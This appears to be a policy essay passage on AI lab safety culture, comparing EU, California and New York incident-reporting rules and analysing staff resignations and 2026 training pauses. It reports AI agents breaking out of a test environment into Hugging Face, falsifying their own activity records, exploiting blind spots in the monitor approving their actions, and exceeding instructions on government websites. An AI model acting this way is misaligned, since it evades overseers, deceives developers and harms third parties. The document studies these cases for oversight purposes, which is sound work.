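| Who it covers | Developers offering models with "systemic risk" in the EU, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, on similar thresholds |
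| Deadline for first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | An EU directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the act | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | None of its own; general state labour law applies |
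| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a lab with $30 billion in annual revenue, a 3% penalty would be $900 million, which is 900 times California's maximum for one violation.

Only the EU's Code deals with culture directly. It asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples. Leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions. Staff report in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. The Code also expects companies to assign separate responsibility for owning risks, monitoring them and providing assurance to the board, much as in the three lines model.

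These are sensible indicators, and the use of reporting channels is a better indicator than survey answers alone. But most of the evidence about a company's culture comes from the company itself, and regulators would find it hard to fine anyone for an unhealthy culture.

California requires large developers to publish a framework that covers incident response and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The state attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The rule also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, and may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal documents separate from their more ambitious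 policies.

### Whether a lab must report an unforeseen event

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights outside the lab.

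California defines a critical safety incident more narrowly. New York's amended law largely follows its definition, which has four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

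A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

The table applies these definitions to three events from OpenAI's tests in 2026 and one invented case. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on any of them.

| Event | EU | California's definition |
|---|---|---|
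| Staff see agents using a message board in May | No, because it led to none of the listed harms | Probably not |
| Agents break into Hugging Face in July | Probably, within 5 days | Doubtful, because nobody died or was injured |
| Agents falsify parts of their own activity records | Probably not, taken alone | Possibly, as deception of the developer |
| A model hides a flaw in hospital software and a patient dies | Yes, within 10 days | Probably, if this counts as losing control |

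Most of the definitions start from the harm, a strength they share with symptom-based emergency procedures. In the EU, a death is reportable even if nobody had thought of its cause beforehand. California's definition uses the word "foreseeable", so it may not cover events that nobody could have foreseen. A court would probably ask what a reasonable developer could have foreseen, so a lab could not exclude a danger just by leaving it out of its own analysis.

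Most of these rules require a report only after serious harm, so their definitions fail to cover near misses. California's clause on deception is an exception, and it is the part most likely to lead to an early report of an unforeseen event. It still wouldn't cover agents that break out of a test environment openly, as OpenAI's agents did when they mostly disclosed what they were doing in their written reasoning.

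The EU act also has a gap for unreleased models, because it mainly covers models that a company has put on the market. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on the unreleased research model, but some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, so the company would have had difficulty arguing that the act did not apply. That argument would have been much stronger if every agent had used the research model. California's law also covers models in internal use.

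The deadlines would not have made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner, because they start when a company learns of an incident or of its model's part in it. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, four days before a five-day deadline would have expired. The important delay came earlier, when staff had seen warning signs but no law required them to tell anyone.

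Whistleblower law has a similar gap. California's special protection would probably cover OpenAI's on-call responders, because they assess incidents. It might not cover a researcher on the team that saw the message board in May, and it excludes contractors. Other laws in California and the EU protect more people, but mainly when those people report a suspected breach of the law. An engineer who has only an odd log entry and a sense that something is wrong has the weakest protection. A lab could fix this itself by promising not to punish anyone, including contractors, who reports a possible danger in good faith, even if no one has broken a rule.

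## Accounts from lab staff, and decisions to pause or cancel

Published rules and laws do not show how people at a lab behave when a launch date is close. Insiders' accounts can partly show this, and so can a lab's conduct when safety requires it to give something up.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team, resigned in 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, under the title "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. His argument has four steps:

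1. OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. The company "has thrived by trial and error", Robinson wrote, in a line that opens Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).
2. This way of working keeps producing failures. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he considered the summer's mistakes typical, given "the speed and flexibility with which people operate".
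3. Failures become more dangerous as models become more capable, and capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to keep AI systems to human goals.
4. People will always make some mistakes, so labs need the layers of backup and the slow, careful planning of nuclear plants, which keep a single mistake from becoming a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

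Trial and error is safe only while a lab learns faster than its models' capacity for harm grows, and while it can recover from the worst failure. Suppose a lab has eight failures in a year that cost $1 million each. Every year it learns from its failures and halves their number, but its models become able to do ten times as much damage per failure. The yearly damage rises from $8 million to $40 million and then to $200 million, although the lab has only two failures in the third year.

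Robinson's second step adds a claim about how common such failures are, which the Hugging Face incident alone could not provide. He saw a dozen launches from the inside, so his view deserves some weight. But it is one person's impression, and his job was to oversee safety reports, not to answer alerts at night.

The remedy in Robinson's fourth step combines careful planning with independent layers of backup. The backups help more with unforeseen events, because they can work even against a failure that nobody planned for, whereas careful planning did not prepare the nuclear industry for Three Mile Island. Planning also takes time, and a nuclear operator may run the same reactor for decades. Robinson wants AI labs to slow down, and a lab that replaces its models several times a year would have to do so to plan as carefully.

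In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Outsiders can partly check this reply because some pauses are public, but it does not address Robinson's complaint about everyday working habits.

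Jan Leike had already made the same complaint when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

### The case for learning from small failures

In 2025, OpenAI explained its reasons for iterative deployment in a post that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated early systems with great caution and initially withheld GPT-2, a language model that now looks harmless. It came to expect a series of gradually more useful systems instead. If each system resembles the one before, a lab can make the next one safer by studying how people use and misuse the current one.

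The best argument for this approach is that planners can prepare only for failures they can imagine, and real use exposes others, ideally while they are still small. The industries Robinson holds up as models also learned this way. Crashes led airlines to start training co-pilots to challenge captains, and a partial meltdown led nuclear operators to rewrite their emergency procedures.

OpenAI paused internal use of a new model that could work on a task for a long time, after the model learned the blind spots of the system that approved its actions. Each step looked acceptable, but the whole sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The company built new tests from the incidents and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. Those tests would have been hard to write in advance.

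After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also built a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs in a simulated version of the original test. The newer Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test recreates an incident OpenAI had already studied, and the company had trained Astra with a special focus on staying within its authority. Even zero attempts in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Four weeks after publishing this result, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over unauthorised behaviour, so the improvement had evidently not fully carried over.

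Learning from failure also requires someone to report it, but no one passed on OpenAI's early warnings in May and June. Customer use could not have exposed the problem either, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had a different objection to the 2025 post. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Thiokol's engineers were likewise expected to prove that launching was unsafe on the night before *Challenger*'s last flight.

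Iterative deployment is a reasonable method for handling frequent, reversible failures, such as a chatbot giving poor medical advice, but a bad one for failures that a lab cannot undo, such as losing control of a copy of its most capable model. OpenAI and Robinson may disagree less about the method than about which kind of failure the latest models are likely to cause.

### Staff who leave and staff who stay

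Robinson was one of many to leave. Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI resigned publicly in a single week of February 2026. Their reasons varied, so the number of resignations does not measure the number of safety complaints. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which raises questions about privacy and trust more than about catastrophes.

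Turnover can weaken a safety culture whatever its cause, because a lab whose senior safety staff keep leaving has fewer people to teach newcomers the way the petty officers did on aircraft carriers. When Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left, Gizmodo listed other safety leaders who had left the company since 2024, including Leike and Brundage.

Outsiders also cannot tell from public resignations how many of the remaining staff agree with those who left. In a lab of 1,000 people, there could be five public resignations if ten employees were worried and half of them left, or if 500 were worried and 1% of them left.

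Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms soon afterwards. But staff who stay still have financial reasons to keep quiet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, at valuations that could reach a trillion dollars, and employees who own shares would lose money if a scandal hurt the sale.

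Some readers of Robinson's essay demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Disclosure would help, but it would not necessarily count against the critics. Those who still own shares are speaking against their own financial interest when they attack the company. Selling everything first leaves a critic freer to speak, which explains the wait but does not make the criticism wrong.

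Current employees sometimes speak publicly. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

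The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of development extends well beyond people who have quit, but it is weak evidence about safety culture. Signing carried little risk once the bosses had signed too, and the letter did not ask anyone to criticise their own employer. An engineer could sign it sincerely and still be afraid to stop her manager's test. The signatories were also self-selected, so the 1,100 names can't be used to estimate what share of the workforce agrees with the letter.

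Pachocki has gone further than the letter. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the need for AI to defend against other AI must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Someone at his level can say this safely, but a junior colleague may not be able to say the same about a particular run.

### Three researchers and an unexplained breach

On 2 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that three alignment and safety researchers had left OpenAI. OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for breaking its rules on access to sensitive company information. It said its investigation had confirmed that they handled such information outside established procedures and broke the trust that its work depends on.

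Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, thought this explanation was not enough. He accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but argued that whether such a drastic and potentially damaging step was justified depended heavily on the type of information.

Achiam is right that the public facts fit very different explanations. If the researchers took trade secrets for their own benefit, the case would not be evidence about safety culture. If they shared evidence of a danger with outsiders after their managers ignored it, the case would be a serious warning, and whistleblower law might protect them, depending on what they disclosed and to whom.

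A just culture depends on staff knowing which acts the company will punish. Colleagues who cannot tell what these three researchers did wrong may decide to report less. OpenAI could reduce that risk without revealing any secret by stating whether the information concerned safety and whether the researchers had first raised a concern internally. An outside reviewer could then confirm the answers.

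### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced four decisions to stop or delay work on their models.

| Announced (2026) | What stopped | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
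| About 1 September, Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | Several weeks |
| 25–26 September, OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites | Until OpenAI was confident of "additional safeguards" |
| 28 September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | No date given |

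The August pause mainly affected reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes an earlier, broader stop. Immediately after the break-in, the company halted its frontier models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access in its research clusters. Staff then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume, and many Astra jobs were still waiting on 18 August. This restart was much stricter than the one on 7 July, before the break-in.

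The September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer. In one, agents found developer keys to a Department of Education system but gathered only public information. In another, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

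Judging by the timing, OpenAI may have paused either as soon as it understood the incidents or because they had become public. The company could settle this by publishing the date its staff first learned of each incident.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of the four. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI's researchers had voiced security concerns about it. OpenAI held the model back shortly before release, after these internal objections, whereas the other three pauses followed incidents in the outside world. The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been useful to show. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Constantin wrote that OpenAI had shelved the launch.

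### Who decided, and under what rule

In its account of the August pause, OpenAI does not say who ordered it, though under the Preparedness Framework it was presumably the company's leaders. The framework's rule for Critical models could justify part of the pause, but it did not cover agents leaving a test environment and attacking another company. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current version. At least part of the pause was therefore a matter of judgement.

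Anthropic's pause seems to have been discretionary too. On 14 August the company said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. The statements are compatible, since a company can pause when its policy does not require it to. But the pause had probably begun by 14 August, so anyone relying on that day's statement would have misunderstood what Anthropic was doing.

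Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. It would be a good sign if she also had the power to block the release, but giving the explanation doesn't show that she did. OpenAI has not said how far below "the bar" the model fell, or which test it failed.

Discretion is useful when something happens that no rule covers, but it also lets the next leaders, or the same leaders under more pressure, decide differently. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

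Cases where a lab goes ahead against internal advice are harder to find, because they rarely become public unless someone resigns. The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how difficult they are to judge from outside. OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September and had launched it by 11 September. The company considered it its most aligned model, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that its written reasoning was harder to monitor, which weakens a safeguard that OpenAI had just made compulsory for its own tests. Everyone at the company may have thought the trade-off acceptable, or several people may have objected in writing, and outsiders can't tell which from the launch alone.

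### What the pauses cost

A decision reveals little about a lab's priorities if the lab loses nothing by making it. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not given a dollar figure. The pauses probably cost less than leaving the chips idle for two weeks would have, because the company could use the chips for other work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring.

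OpenAI has published an estimate that its new monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they check. If total computing power is fixed, about a sixth of it goes to monitoring, and over a year the lab loses as much of that work as it would in a pause of almost nine weeks. The monitoring is therefore a larger sacrifice than the two-week pause, at least for the work it covers. It is also less visible and easier to reduce quietly.

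Pausing also benefited the companies. Politicians were pressing them to slow down, and investors in a public share sale would want to know that their models were under control. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, without slowing so much that customers would leave. The pauses still have value, since a model in a paused run does no harm whatever the reason for the pause. But the test of a safety culture is whether the companies would also pause without outside scrutiny, and these motives make it risky to predict that they would.

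The main risk of a long pause is losing ground to competitors. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September, though agreement would be hard to reach. Pachocki had told reporters in August that the industry should start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries", Fortune (2026) reported. Until such an agreement exists, short pauses after an incident set a lab back the least, and they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a long one.

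### What a staff survey and a log of halts would add

A representative survey of current staff could test Robinson's claim that the summer's mistakes were typical. Respondents could report, for example, whether they had seen a run continue in the past six months after someone asked for it to stop. A random sample of 400 people would give the share who had to within about five percentage points, if nearly all of them answered. Asking the same questions at several labs would also show whether OpenAI, which has the best-documented failures, has an unusual culture or has only had more publicity.

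A published log of halted runs and launches would have to include the requests that managers refused, so that outsiders could see how often a lab agrees to halt when staff ask. Suppose two labs each announce three halts in a year, after staff at the first asked for four and staff at the second asked for 60. The first lab agreed to 75% of the requests and the second to 5%, but a log of halts alone would show three at each.

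Each entry in a log of requests to halt work could give the date, the requester's role, the person who decided, the rule they applied, how long they took and what the halt cost. A lab could publish the log every quarter, leaving out details that would help an attacker. An outside auditor would also need to look for requests that managers had talked people out of making.

The log should also record what was found after each halt. If every halt proved justified, that would be concerning, because it would suggest that the lab stops work only when it is almost certain of danger. A lab that stops early enough to catch unforeseen problems will have many entries in which an engineer halted a run and colleagues investigated and found nothing wrong.
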